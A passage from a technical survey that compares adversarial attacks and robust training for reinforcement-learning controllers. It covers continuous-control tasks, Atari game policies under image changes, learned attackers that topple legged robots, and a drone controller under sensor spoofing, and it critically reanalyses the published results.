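It is hard to assess whether observation training protects against action attacks, because the action attacks at the sizes in the first table were too weak. Under them, plain PPO scored 921 on the pendulum, 886 in FingerSpin and at least 896 in CheetahRun, close to its scores without an attack. On the pendulum, the observation-trained policy scored within half a per cent of the action-trained one, but action training itself gave almost no protection.

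Stronger action attacks gave inconsistent results. In FingerSpin, some observation-trained policies scored about half as much as action-trained policies of the same nominal strength. On the pendulum, one observation-trained policy scored 72% more than its action-trained counterpart. Under the strongest action attack on the pendulum, the policy trained on that attack scored 542, below plain PPO's 812, so the transferred fraction is meaningless there.

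Erdem and Üre say that neither kind of robustness implies the other, and their data show clear failures in both directions. But only action training repeatedly tended to make policies less robust to the other kind of attack, on observations. It remains unknown whether observation training would similarly reduce robustness to action attacks if those attacks were equally damaging.

### Attacks on both stages at once

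Mixed attacks are unseen in the fourth sense for policies trained at one stage, because each policy has trained against only half of the attack. No scores are tabulated for plain PPO under these attacks, so the true transferred fraction cannot be calculated. The noise-trained policy can serve as a rough substitute for the baseline, although it had some training at both stages and performs worse than plain PPO when there is no attack.

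| Training | Mixed attacker | Pendulum | Finger | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Naive | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Observations | ASA | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Actions | Naive | −2.88 | −0.35 | −0.79 |
| Actions | ASA | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

Against the naive attacker, observation training helped on all three tasks and action training left the policy worse off than random noise did. Against the ASA attacker, action training helped more on the pendulum and in CheetahRun. Erdem and Üre suggest that the naive attacker concentrates on observations, because the action-trained policies did poorly against it. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scores measure the damage done, not how much of each limit the attacker used.

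Some of these means also include complete failures. On the pendulum, the action-trained policy averaged 196.8 under the naive attacker, with a standard deviation of 393.6, exactly twice the mean. This would happen if the policy scored nothing in 16 of the 20 episodes and about 984 in the other four. Four successes in 20 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 42% for the success rate. The gap to the observation-trained policy is still clear, but the fraction of −2.88 is far less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

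In FingerSpin, the ASA attacker defeated both single-stage policies, which scored 12 and 17, while ASA-PPO scored 798. ASA-PPO had trained on both stages, so its score is not an example of zero-shot transfer. Each mixed-trained policy faced only the mixed attacker it had trained with, so there is no evidence of how ASA-PPO would do against a different one.

ASA-PPO beat the naively trained policy when either actions or observations were attacked alone. Under action attacks, it scored 922, 875 and 890 on the three tasks, compared with 921, 817 and 855 for the naively trained policy. Its advantage under observation attacks was clearest on the pendulum. Erdem and Üre attribute ASA-PPO's advantage to the naive attacker's emphasis on observations. That would explain why the naively trained policy was weaker under action attacks, but training mainly against observation attacks should have made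 it strong against them.

ASA-PPO's advantage over other training is less consistent. Under action-only attacks at these sizes, standard PPO was one point behind ASA-PPO on the pendulum and slightly ahead in the other two tasks, whereas Erdem and Üre report that ASA-PPO substantially outperforms standard PPO under such attacks. The observation-trained policy also beat ASA-PPO against observation attacks in FingerSpin and CheetahRun.

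### The cost without an attack

At the sizes in the first table, robust training reduced undisturbed performance only slightly. ASA-PPO scored 0.1% lower than plain PPO on the pendulum, 4.9% lower in FingerSpin and 1.3% lower in CheetahRun. Observation training improved the FingerSpin score. Training with random noise caused the largest losses, at 19%, 6% and 10% on the same three tasks.

Training against stronger attacks lowered undisturbed scores more. Observation training at size 0.25 lowered them by 9%, 16% and 7%, while action training at the same nominal size lowered them by 1%, 8% and 1%. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) connects this kind of conflict between robustness and undisturbed performance to Zhang's proof that a best policy against observation attacks may not exist. The proof shows that a conflict can arise, but its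 size has to be measured in experiments.

Erdem and Üre also tested the policies under changed physics, without retraining. They varied the mass in two tasks and the damping in FingerSpin from a quarter to twice the normal value. The mixed-trained policies coped moderately well with small changes, but at the extremes their scores fell more sharply than those of the policies trained at a single stage. Training at two stages thus did not make the policies robust to large changes at a third, the dynamics. Erdem and Üre suggest that training against a stronger attacker, with a budget at each stage, may have left these policies less able to adapt to new dynamics. They propose combining mixed training with domain randomisation.

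## Game-playing policies trained on pixel noise, tested on other image changes

Erdem and Üre changed the stage of the attack between training and testing. Protection can also fail to transfer when the stage and channel stay the same and only the form of the attack changes, which is the sense of "unseen" closest to the training conditions. Several experiments show this with policies that play Atari games from the screen image. The policies were trained against one kind of image change and tested against another.

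### What a limit on pixel changes leaves out

These policies are deep Q-networks (DQNs). The network takes an image s as input, typically 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimates the future reward Q(s, a) of each possible action a. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Designers usually harden such a policy against an L∞ attack, which can change every pixel by up to ε. The value of ε is commonly 1/255, one step on a scale of 256 grey levels.

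SA-DDQN adapts the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues to these networks. For each training image it considers the permitted false image ŝ that most favours a wrong action, and adds the penalty

max{ max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

where a* is the best action for the true image. The penalty stops falling once a* leads every other action by c. RADIAL, the method of *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), calculates upper and lower limits on each Q over all permitted images. It penalises the policy when the range for a worse action overlaps the range for a better one.

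Many changes that a person barely notices fall far outside this limit. Adding 20 grey levels to the whole image leaves every shape intact but changes each pixel by 20 times the limit. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel changes the pixels at the edge of a white ball on a black background by 255 levels. Rotating an 84-by-84 image by 1.4 degrees moves its corners by about 1.5 pixels and changes pixels along sharp edges in a similar way. A median blur replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, so a 3-by-3 blur erases any isolated object of four pixels or fewer. That could include the ball in Pong, whose position the policy needs.

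### Hardened and ordinary policies under the same changes

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested six such changes: brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, a change of perspective, blur, rotation and shift. None of them uses any knowledge of the policy. The measure of damage is

impact = (clean score − score under the change) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

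so 0 means no loss and 1 means total collapse. All results come from ten runs.

The first experiment used ordinary policies for five games: BankHeist, JamesBond, Pong, Riverraid and TimePilot. For comparison, Korkmaz ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to the image that makes the policy prefer a different action. In 24 of the 30 combinations of game and simple image change, the simple change did at least as much damage as this attack.

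To compare how visible the changes were, Korkmaz used LPIPS, a distance that approximates human judgement. It feeds both images through a neural network and adds up the differences between the network's internal activations. By this measure, the simple change was closer to the original than the Carlini–Wagner image in 27 of the 30 combinations. Some settings still look conspicuous. In Riverraid, the brightness and contrast change multiplies each pixel by 2.4 and subtracts 275. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this turns everything darker than level 115 black.

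The second experiment compared hardened and ordinary policies on BankHeist and Pong at the same settings. The table gives the impact.

| Image change | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
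| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Nearly every policy collapsed, so the table mostly shows that pixel-noise training gave no useful protection. It does not show that the training did harm. SA-DDQN lost less than the ordinary policy in five of the twelve cases and more in four. RADIAL lost less in three and more in seven, but never by more than 0.04. The only big difference was for blur in BankHeist, where SA-DDQN lost almost nothing and the ordinary policy lost nearly everything.

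Korkmaz's claim that hardened policies are less robust than ordinary ones depends mainly on another test that varied the strength of four of the changes. At brightness offsets between 3.1 and 20, the hardened policy lost almost all its reward, while the ordinary one lost almost none. The table above uses an offset of 40 and adds a contrast change, which is enough to make both policies fail. The harm from hardening therefore shows at moderate strengths but not at high ones.

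An offset of 3.1 to 20 is also larger than the change of one grey level used to train the hardened policies. The size of the change may therefore explain part of the failure, as in the study by Schott, Gherbi and colleagues. But size alone can't explain why the hardened policies did worse than policies without this training.

### A shift towards low frequencies

Korkmaz (2021) had already found a possible mechanism in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe gradual variations, and a uniform change in brightness affects only the lowest frequency, zero. High frequencies describe fine detail, such as the speckle of pixel noise.

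Korkmaz ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on SA-DDQN and ordinary policies for RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, keeping only changes below 1/255 that altered the chosen action. (That such changes existed at all means that SA-DDQN's protection was incomplete even inside its own limit.) For each of these changes, Korkmaz added up the energy at every frequency f:

E(f) = sum of |F(u, v)|² over all u, v with max(u, v) = f

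where F is the Fourier transform. The changes that fooled the hardened policies had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that fooled the ordinary ones. Korkmaz concludes, cautiously, that hardened policies "may be more sensitive" to low-frequency changes.

The caution is justified, because the energy distribution shows only which changes are *relatively* easiest for the attacker. If training doubled a policy's tolerance of fine noise and left its tolerance of broad changes the same, the easiest attack would move to low frequencies even though the policy had become no more vulnerable to them. The 2023 brightness test does show actual harm, but only for the strengths and policies tested.

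A second method in the 2021 study set each pixel to zero in turn and measured how much estimated value the policy lost by acting on the altered image. Hardening changed which pixels mattered and greatly reduced their number. Korkmaz measures this with the ratio of the sum of the losses to the square root of their summed squares, which equals √n if n pixels matter equally and the rest not at all. Squaring the published ratios gives an effective number of sensitive pixels, which fell from about 2,480 to 4 for Pong, from 1,475 to 24 for BankHeist, and from 2,890 to 420 for Freeway. However, changing a single pixel adds equal energy at all frequencies, so this result supports the idea that hardening moves sensitivities, but not the narrower idea that it moves them to low frequencies.

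Hardened policies also remain sensitive to some perturbations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) reports that a perturbation computed on an ordinary policy for the game CrazyClimber lowered the scores of hardened policies by 55% in RoadRunner and 66% in Pong.

### Does the conclusion hold?

The impact measure compares each policy with its own clean score, which partly accounts for the possibility that hardened policies simply play worse. A fall from 500 to 250 has the same impact as a fall from 1,000 to 500. RADIAL's developers also report that training at 1/255 did not reduce clean performance. A hardened policy could still have learned a more fragile way to reach the same score, but that would be a real drawback of the training, not a flaw in the measurement.

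Differences in network design are harder to rule out. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* describes a policy that had no robust training but withstood small pixel attacks about as well as SA-DQN. The policy was trained with another algorithm, A3C. The paper attributes its robustness partly to layers that keep only the largest value in each patch of the image, and partly to the randomness in A3C's training.

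*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the better check, a repetition by other researchers. It tested four of the image changes on Pong, scored from −21 to 21, and on Freeway, where an undisturbed DQN scores 34.1. It compared a plain DQN with SA-DQN, which uses the same kind of penalty as SA-DDQN, and DMBP. DMBP instead passes the image and recent history through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and gives the policy the cleaned-up image.

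| Image change | Pong, DQN | Pong, SA-DQN | Pong, DMBP | Freeway, DQN | Freeway, SA-DQN | Freeway, DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN did better than the plain DQN in five of the eight cases, equally badly in one, and worse in two, both on Freeway. Negative transfer between kinds of image change therefore occurs, but it is not the rule. When brightness was changed on Pong, SA-DQN scored 32 points higher than the plain DQN, which is the opposite of Korkmaz's main example, perhaps because the settings differed.

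The evidence for the frequency explanation is also mixed. Blur removes fine detail, so a policy that has learned to ignore fine noise should cope with it better, and SA-DDQN and SA-DQN did so in both studies. If the explanation is right, hardened policies should also have been weakest against changes in brightness and contrast, but in this retest they were not. Compression also removes fine detail, yet hardening helped little or not at all against compression artefacts.

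*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* cites the 2023 study for the weaker claim that robust policies "remain susceptible" to such changes. The evidence supports this claim much better than the claim that ordinary training produces more robust policies.

DMBP's results matter more for transfer because its diffusion model had trained only on clean images, which makes every score in the table zero-shot. DMBP still beat both other policies in all eight cases. Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on random rotations and shifts and tested it on Pong at Korkmaz's stronger settings, a rotation of 3 degrees and a shift of two pixels by one. It scored 20 and 18.8, whereas Korkmaz's ordinary policies had scored −20.6 and −21 and the hardened ones had failed completely. If the fine-tuned model's scores serve as the trained-for scores, the transferred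 fraction from pixel-noise training is −0.01 for rotation and 0 for shift. This is a rough estimate because it mixes two studies and two kinds of defence, but the fine-tuned model's scores do show that the images still contained enough information to play well.

Sun and colleagues also dispute that these stronger changes are invisible. They find that people can easily spot both of them in Pong.

### Changing what the image shows

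Rotating an image or changing its brightness doesn't change the content of the scene. The Pong ball stays at the same distance from the paddle, and a diffusion model can often recover the original image. Sun and colleagues' own attack, SHIFT, changes the content by producing realistic images in which, for example, the pedestrians on a crossing have disappeared. Pixel noise can't remove the pedestrians, even at 15 grey levels per pixel.

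SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O changes part of the scene and keeps the rest close to the truth. SHIFT-I shows the policy a false but self-consistent sequence of events, such as a car having already passed the crossing when it hasn't. Both assume an attacker who knows the policy and its defences and sees the true state at every step.

Sun and colleagues tested five defences in four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and the driving simulator AirSim. Three of the defences, SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, train for the worst change within a pixel limit. The other two, DP-DQN and DMBP, use diffusion models. The table gives mean scores over ten runs with an attack at every step.

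| Defence | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no attack | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| None | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
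| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In BankHeist, where the undisturbed score is 680, no defence kept more than 20 points, and in RoadRunner none kept more than 1,100 out of 13,500. Sun and colleagues report losses of more than 50% in various environments. In Freeway, however, SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and DMBP all kept more than half of the undisturbed DQN's score. Some policies also did better when attacked less often. In Doom, when SHIFT-O acted on only a quarter of the steps, five of the six policies scored between 55 and 65, compared with 75 for an undisturbed DQN.

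Transfer from pixel-noise training again depends on the task. On Freeway, all three pixel-trained policies beat the undefended DQN under both versions of the attack, by up to 19 points. In AirSim, all three did worse than the undefended DQN. The published scores include a result without the attack only for the undefended DQN, so the pixel-trained policies may have driven worse in AirSim even without the attack.

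Diffusion defences that withstand familiar attacks can still fail against new ones. On Freeway, DP-DQN scored between 28.5 and 30.8 under seven pixel-bounded attacks, including some that changed pixels by up to 15 grey levels, but only 10.6 under SHIFT-I. These defences turn implausible images into plausible ones, but SHIFT's images are already plausible. As with a false GPS position, nothing in the observation itself looks wrong. Sun and colleagues note that a policy could detect SHIFT-I if it had access to even one true state before the attack succeeded.

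Like a pixel limit, a perceptual distance such as LPIPS does not measure how much an image change alters the right action. On Freeway, SHIFT-O's images had a smaller LPIPS distance from the originals (0.0008) than images with pixel noise of a single grey level (0.0018 or more). A car or a ball covers few pixels, so moving or removing it barely affects a score for the whole picture, even though it may be the only thing that matters for the policy.

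### Newer defences

Work in 2026 has tested a wider range of image changes. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) presents a method for adapting a robot's camera images before they reach its controller, and tests it with several kinds of image degradation that alternate within a single episode. These changes are natural, not chosen by an attacker.

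*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) studies attacks on world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop. Like SHIFT, these attacks are meant to make the model perceive a different state, but they keep pixel changes within a limit. In one navigation task, the paper's defence cut the success rate of an attack not designed to counter it from 100% to at most 10%. An attack designed to counter the defence was much more effective in a control test with a limit of 16 grey levels. It reduced the mean return to between 86 and 91, close to the 77 without any defence.

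## A walking robot attacked through commands, sensors and pushes

A walking robot faces several kinds of interference at once, whereas the Atari policies had only one input, the screen image. Designers usually prepare the robot with domain randomisation, which here covers random pushes, sensor noise, masses and friction. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this preparation holds up against an attacker that learns when and how to interfere.

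### The robot and its controllers

Shi and colleagues attacked two main controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. The simpler one, the "didactic" policy, is blind. It calculates target joint angles from the user's velocity command, the direction of gravity, the body's velocity, the joints' positions and velocities, and its own last output. Its training included no random pushes.

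The other, the Miki policy, is much harder to topple. It also reads 208 height samples of the surrounding terrain and has a memory. Its training included random disturbances. The winning team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in underground environments, and it rarely fails in the field.

### Three channels with tight limits

Against the Miki policy, the attacker could use three channels:

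| Channel | What the attacker changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| User commands | Requested speed forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| User commands | Requested turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Observations | Estimated roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| External pushes | Force on the feet | ±15 N |

User commands are instructions to the policy, not its output to the motors. They correspond to the reference gₜ in the control loop, so they fall outside the three stages. The pushes belong to the dynamics stage, and the study includes no attacks on the action stage.

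Shi and colleagues kept the limits realistic. The robot's own estimator made errors of almost 3° on a flat indoor floor, and 15 newtons is roughly the weight of 1.5 kilograms. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per time step of 0.02 seconds, so an attack needed at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to full strength. They excluded the joint sensors because modern ones are very accurate. They also excluded the terrain heights, which they acknowledge are probably vulnerable too.

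### What the attacker maximises

The attacker is a second network that reads the same observations as the policy. It trains with PPO against a frozen copy of the policy to maximise

E[sum over t of γᵗ(−aliveₜ + auxₜ)] − λ × (product of the layers' norms)

The term alive is 1 until the robot fails, so the attacker does best by causing a failure quickly. The term aux adds small rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and driving the joint torques past their limits. These rewards let the attacker start learning before it has caused its first fall.

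The last term keeps the attack smooth. It uses the layer-by-layer upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from the linear-control section, but applies it to the attacker instead of the policy. Without this term, the attacker switched back and forth between its extremes, which real estimation errors rarely do.

Unlike the game in RARL, this one is not zero-sum. Shi and colleagues also tried an attacker whose reward was the negative of the policy's, and it never made the robot fall. A fall ends the episode with a reward of zero, whereas a robot that walks badly keeps receiving penalties, so this attacker gained more from bad walking than from a fall. A controller that withstands a zero-sum attacker may therefore still be easy to topple.

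### Which channels topple the robot

Shi and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each of the seven combinations of channels. Attackers limited to one channel could not topple the robot running the Miki policy, but those using any two channels or all three could. The satellite controller similarly tolerated a large error in either actuator alone but not a 10% error in both.

Part of the effect may come from the total size of the attack, because each added channel can be attacked up to its own full limit. Doubling the limit on one channel would show whether the combination itself matters. The results are also only pass or fail, and the unsuccessful attackers may have missed attacks that work. The outcome also depends closely on the limits. With user commands and orientation both under attack, the robot stayed up when the orientation error was limited to 2° but fell when the limit was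 3°.

An attacker can also use different channels for different purposes in one attack. In simulation, an attacker that could see the terrain used the user commands to turn the robot at the edge of some stairs, then made it fall. On flat ground it attacked immediately. A real attacker would rarely have access to everything the controller reads, but *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, suggests that a video feed could show the robot's stride well enough to time an attack for when its footing is weakest.

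The same method also toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot that used model predictive control instead of a neural policy. Model predictive control plans each movement from equations of motion.

### Random pushes and learned pushes

Standard robustness tests push a robot at random. Shi and colleagues ran four such tests on the didactic policy, with forces of up to 100 newtons on each axis, and the robot did not fall in any of 1,000 trials. That puts the failure rate under random pushes below about 0.3%. A learned attacker with the same force limit made the robot fall every time.

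Some of that advantage may come from speed, because the attacker could change its push at every control step, while in two of the random tests the push changed only every two seconds. But a slower attacker, which changed its output five times a second and could also alter the user commands, still toppled the robot after 1.38 seconds on average. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the robot using joysticks. Three succeeded, and the fastest needed an average of 4 seconds.

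The didactic policy had never trained with pushes, so these results don't show how much domain randomisation helps. To test this, Shi and colleagues trained two more policies that received terrain information, one without random disturbances and one with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. They trained a new attacker against each policy, then lowered the force limit until the robot stayed up. They also fine-tuned the randomised policy on learned attacks and tested it the same way against another new attacker.

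The randomised policy withstood larger pushes than the plain one, but a learned attacker could still knock it over with pushes no stronger than the 100-newton limit used in training. The fine-tuned policy withstood the largest pushes, and the improvement was clearest on uneven ground.

The order of these three force limits shows that training on random pushes gave part of the protection against learned pushes that training on learned attacks gave. The transferred fraction is therefore between 0 and 1, but a more exact value is hard to state because Shi and colleagues present the limits only in a chart.

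### Fine-tuning on the discovered attacks

To make the Miki policy more robust, Shi and colleagues trained an attacker to use all three channels, then continued training the policy in simulation. During this training, the learned attacker replaced the random disturbances with a probability of 5%. They kept the probability low because a robot that falls too often in training becomes overcautious.

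They then trained new attackers against the tuned controller, and these failed to topple it even with orientation errors of up to 5°. This is a much better test than replaying the old attacks, because Vinitsky and colleagues found that controllers can overfit to a single attacker. The tuning barely affected how closely the robot followed the requested speed, with the average error changing by at most 0.008 metres per second on flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones.

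However, Shi and colleagues tested the tuned controller only against new attackers that used the same channels as the first, so the study doesn't show that robustness transfers to an unseen channel. A suitable test would be to tune the controller against attacks on user commands and orientation, and then attack it through user commands and pushes.

Two smaller experiments with the didactic policy suggest that such transfer isn't guaranteed. In the first, the attacker could push the robot sideways in only one direction. After the policy was fine-tuned on these attacks, a new attacker that could push both ways toppled the robot again, mostly with pushes in the other direction. In the second, the policy's initial training included random forces, but only within 45° of the line from front to back. The first attacker toppled the robot with pushes to the left. Fine-tuning fixed this, but a second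 attacker found that the robot was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. The robot resisted both only after a second round of fine-tuning.

A four-legged robot is nearly symmetrical, so a reaction that prevents a fall to the left should, when mirrored, prevent one to the right. The network did not learn this by itself, so protection against a force in one direction did not transfer to the same force in the other direction. A defence against one channel may therefore not work against a similar one.

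### What happened on the real robot

On the real ANYmal, Shi and colleagues attacked only the user commands and the orientation estimate, because they could not reproduce the simulated pushes accurately. They tested on flat ground and stopped the attacks before the robot hit the floor. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance when the orientation error could reach 3°, but not when it was limited to 2°. The tuned controller withstood the new attacks at 5° on hardware too, even while an operator pushed the robot.

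The original controller quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, where the tuned one recovered. The tuned controller also walked over rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and a stony mountain road. These trials come closest to testing conditions outside the tuning, but Shi and colleagues give no success rates for them. Every attack that used pushes, alone or with other channels, took place only in simulation, as did the measurements of the smallest push that topples each policy.

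### Later work on two-legged robots

More recent studies apply similar training to robots that fall more easily. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) trained a 20-kilogram biped against an attacker that altered the user commands, altered the measured direction of gravity, and pushed on the feet. Under the strongest random noise on the user commands, this policy succeeded in 73 of 100 simulated runs, while a policy trained without the attacker succeeded in 12.

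Maslennikov and colleagues also applied constant forces of up to 30 newtons per axis to the torso, where the attacker had never pushed. The average time before a fall rose from 8.48 to 9.71 seconds in a 10-second test. This is modest evidence that robustness transfers from one part of the body to another, although both policies had also trained with sudden random pushes. They did not train a new attacker against the finished policy.

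*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) directly compares random and learned disturbances on the Unitree G1 humanoid. The learned attacker could alter the robot's sensor readings, the policy's actions, the joint controllers' gains and the joint torques. It received a fixed penalty for every step on which it attacked, so it learned to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the first step onto a staircase. The random disturbances used the same channels and limits. The table gives success rates in simulation.

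| Disturbance in the test | Trained with none | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Learned attacker | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

The transferred fraction from random to learned disturbances is 0. In the other direction it is (97.4 − 77.3) / (94.4 − 77.3) = 1.18, so training with the attacker protected against random disturbances better than training on those disturbances did. Both figures are less certain because the adversarial training started from an already trained policy, which may have been exposed to random disturbances before, and because Zhang, Cao and colleagues don't say whether the attacker in the final test was new.

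The robot trained with the attacker also did better on real ground, which the attacker had not altered. In 20 attempts on each of five surfaces (slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass), it succeeded 90 times out of 100, while the robot trained with random disturbances succeeded 64 times.

Both 2025 studies also penalise the policy when its response to a mirrored situation is not the mirror image of its original response. This should help protection against pushes from the left carry over to pushes from the right, but neither study tests that.

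Random disturbances can also be made more varied without adding an attacker that chooses them to do harm. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) drew random weights for a small network at the start of each episode. The network turned the current state of a 100-kilogram humanoid into extra joint torques of up to 50 newton metres and forces on the body of up to 80 newtons. The disturbances therefore changed with the robot's movement, as friction in a joint does.

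In simulation, policies trained this way completed 99.7% of episodes with varied masses and friction, although they had not trained on those variations, compared with 94.1% for policies that had. When Cha and colleagues added springs to the joints, the new policies kept walking, at 0.36 metres per second out of a requested 0.8. Two of the three conventionally randomised policies fell and the third made no progress, though these policies were already slow before the change, at 0.42 metres per second. On a real gym mat 6 centimetres thick, all the conventional policies fell and all the new ones stayed up. Cha and colleagues did not test either kind against a learned attacker, so it is unknown whether richer random disturbances would have prevented the total failure that Zhang, Cao and colleagues found.

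## A drone controller trained on one spoofed sensor and tested on another

Dash and colleagues trained one copy of ARMOR, a learned controller for a simulated quadcopter, with false GPS positions and then attacked its gyroscope. They trained another copy with false gyroscope readings and attacked its GPS. Both tests measure transfer to a new channel at the same stage of the control loop. None of the walking-robot studies trained a policy on false readings from one sensor and then falsified a different one.

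ARMOR uses teacher-student training instead of training against a learned attacker. One network learns with information that exists only in simulation, and a second network learns to produce the same output from onboard data.

### A teacher with full information about the attack

The teacher encoder has two inputs. One is the drone's state oₜ, a list of twelve numbers. The other, xₜ, is privileged information about the attack: which sensor it targets, which parts of the state it corrupts, how large the bias is and how long it lasts. In Dash and colleagues' example, the target is the GPS and the bias is −5 metres along the x-axis.

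The encoder is a variational autoencoder, a network that turns its input into a short vector from which a second network, the decoder, can reconstruct the input. This vector is the latent state. The encoder describes it by a mean and a variance for each of its 20 components, and also predicts the type of attack. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L_teacher = L_recon + L_KL + L_aux

L_recon is the reconstruction error, and L_aux penalises wrong predictions of the attack type. L_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the latent state's distribution lies from a reference distribution. With the usual reference, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a component with mean μ and variance σ² adds

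½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

to the loss. This is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, in which case the component carries no information. The term therefore discourages the encoder from recording details that the other two losses do not require.

The policy trains with PPO alongside the teacher and receives only the latent state. ARMOR builds on an earlier controller for a four-legged robot, whose policy also received the raw observations. Dash and colleagues removed that input so that a false reading can affect the policy only through the encoder.

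The teacher's task is fairly easy. If the GPS reading is 5 metres too low and xₜ contains the bias of −5, subtracting the bias from the reading gives the true position. A real drone doesn't have xₜ, so the second stage has to replace it.

### A student that infers the attack from history

The student encoder is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. Its input, Hₜ, is the last 200 states as the onboard sensors report them, without xₜ. It trains on the loss

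L_student = ‖lₜ(Hₜ) − l̄ₜ(oₜ, xₜ)‖² + ‖aₜ(lₜ) − aₜ(l̄ₜ)‖² + L_attack

where l̄ₜ is the teacher's latent state, lₜ is the student's, and aₜ(·) is the action that the policy takes on reading each of them. The first term makes the student's latent state match the teacher's. The second penalises differences in the resulting action, because a small error in the latent state may matter a great deal to the policy and a large one may not matter at all. L_attack penalises wrong predictions of the attack type.

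The policy itself does not change in this stage. In flight, the student's latent state simply takes the place of the teacher's.

### Scores on the sensors used in training

Dash and colleagues tested ARMOR in PyBullet, a physics simulator, on missions to randomly chosen points. They injected the false readings with RAVAGE, a tool from the same laboratory that imitates real attack signals. They counted a mission as a success if the drone ended within 5 metres of its goal, and as a crash if the drone's state left preset safety bounds.

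The paper compares ARMOR with two other methods. One, the Hybrid Recovery Policy (HRP), combines a neural policy with a conventional stabilising controller, which takes over when the drone leaves a safe region. The other is a version of RARL whose attacker falsifies sensor readings. The table gives the success rates.

| Sensor | Pattern of bias | Size of bias | Longest attack | HRP | RARL | ARMOR |
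|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Drift | 1–20 m | 60 s | 40% | 82% | 87% |
| Gyroscope | Oscillation | 1–90° | 60 s | 32% | 78% | 83% |
| Accelerometer | Oscillation | 0.5–1 m/s² | 30 s | 30% | 80% | 83% |
| Magnetometer | Random | 10–90° | 60 s | 62% | 92% | 94% |
| Optical flow | Random | 0.1–0.5 m/s | 30 s | 46% | 83% | 90% |

ARMOR beat RARL by only 2 to 7 points, and neither crashed. They differed mainly in training time. RARL took nearly 1.2 million simulation steps to reach a reward of 2,100, while ARMOR took fewer than 600,000. Without attacks, ARMOR earned about the same reward as Baseline-RL, a PPO policy that reads the state directly, without an encoder. Baseline-RL crashed on every mission under the GPS and gyroscope attacks.

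Some of ARMOR's failures are hard to interpret. Under GPS attack, it failed 13% of its missions without crashing, although its average distance from the ideal position was only 0.1 metres. The drone may have run out of time on those missions, but the paper does not give the cause. The 5-metre threshold is generous, since the goal in training was a sphere with a radius of 0.1 metres.

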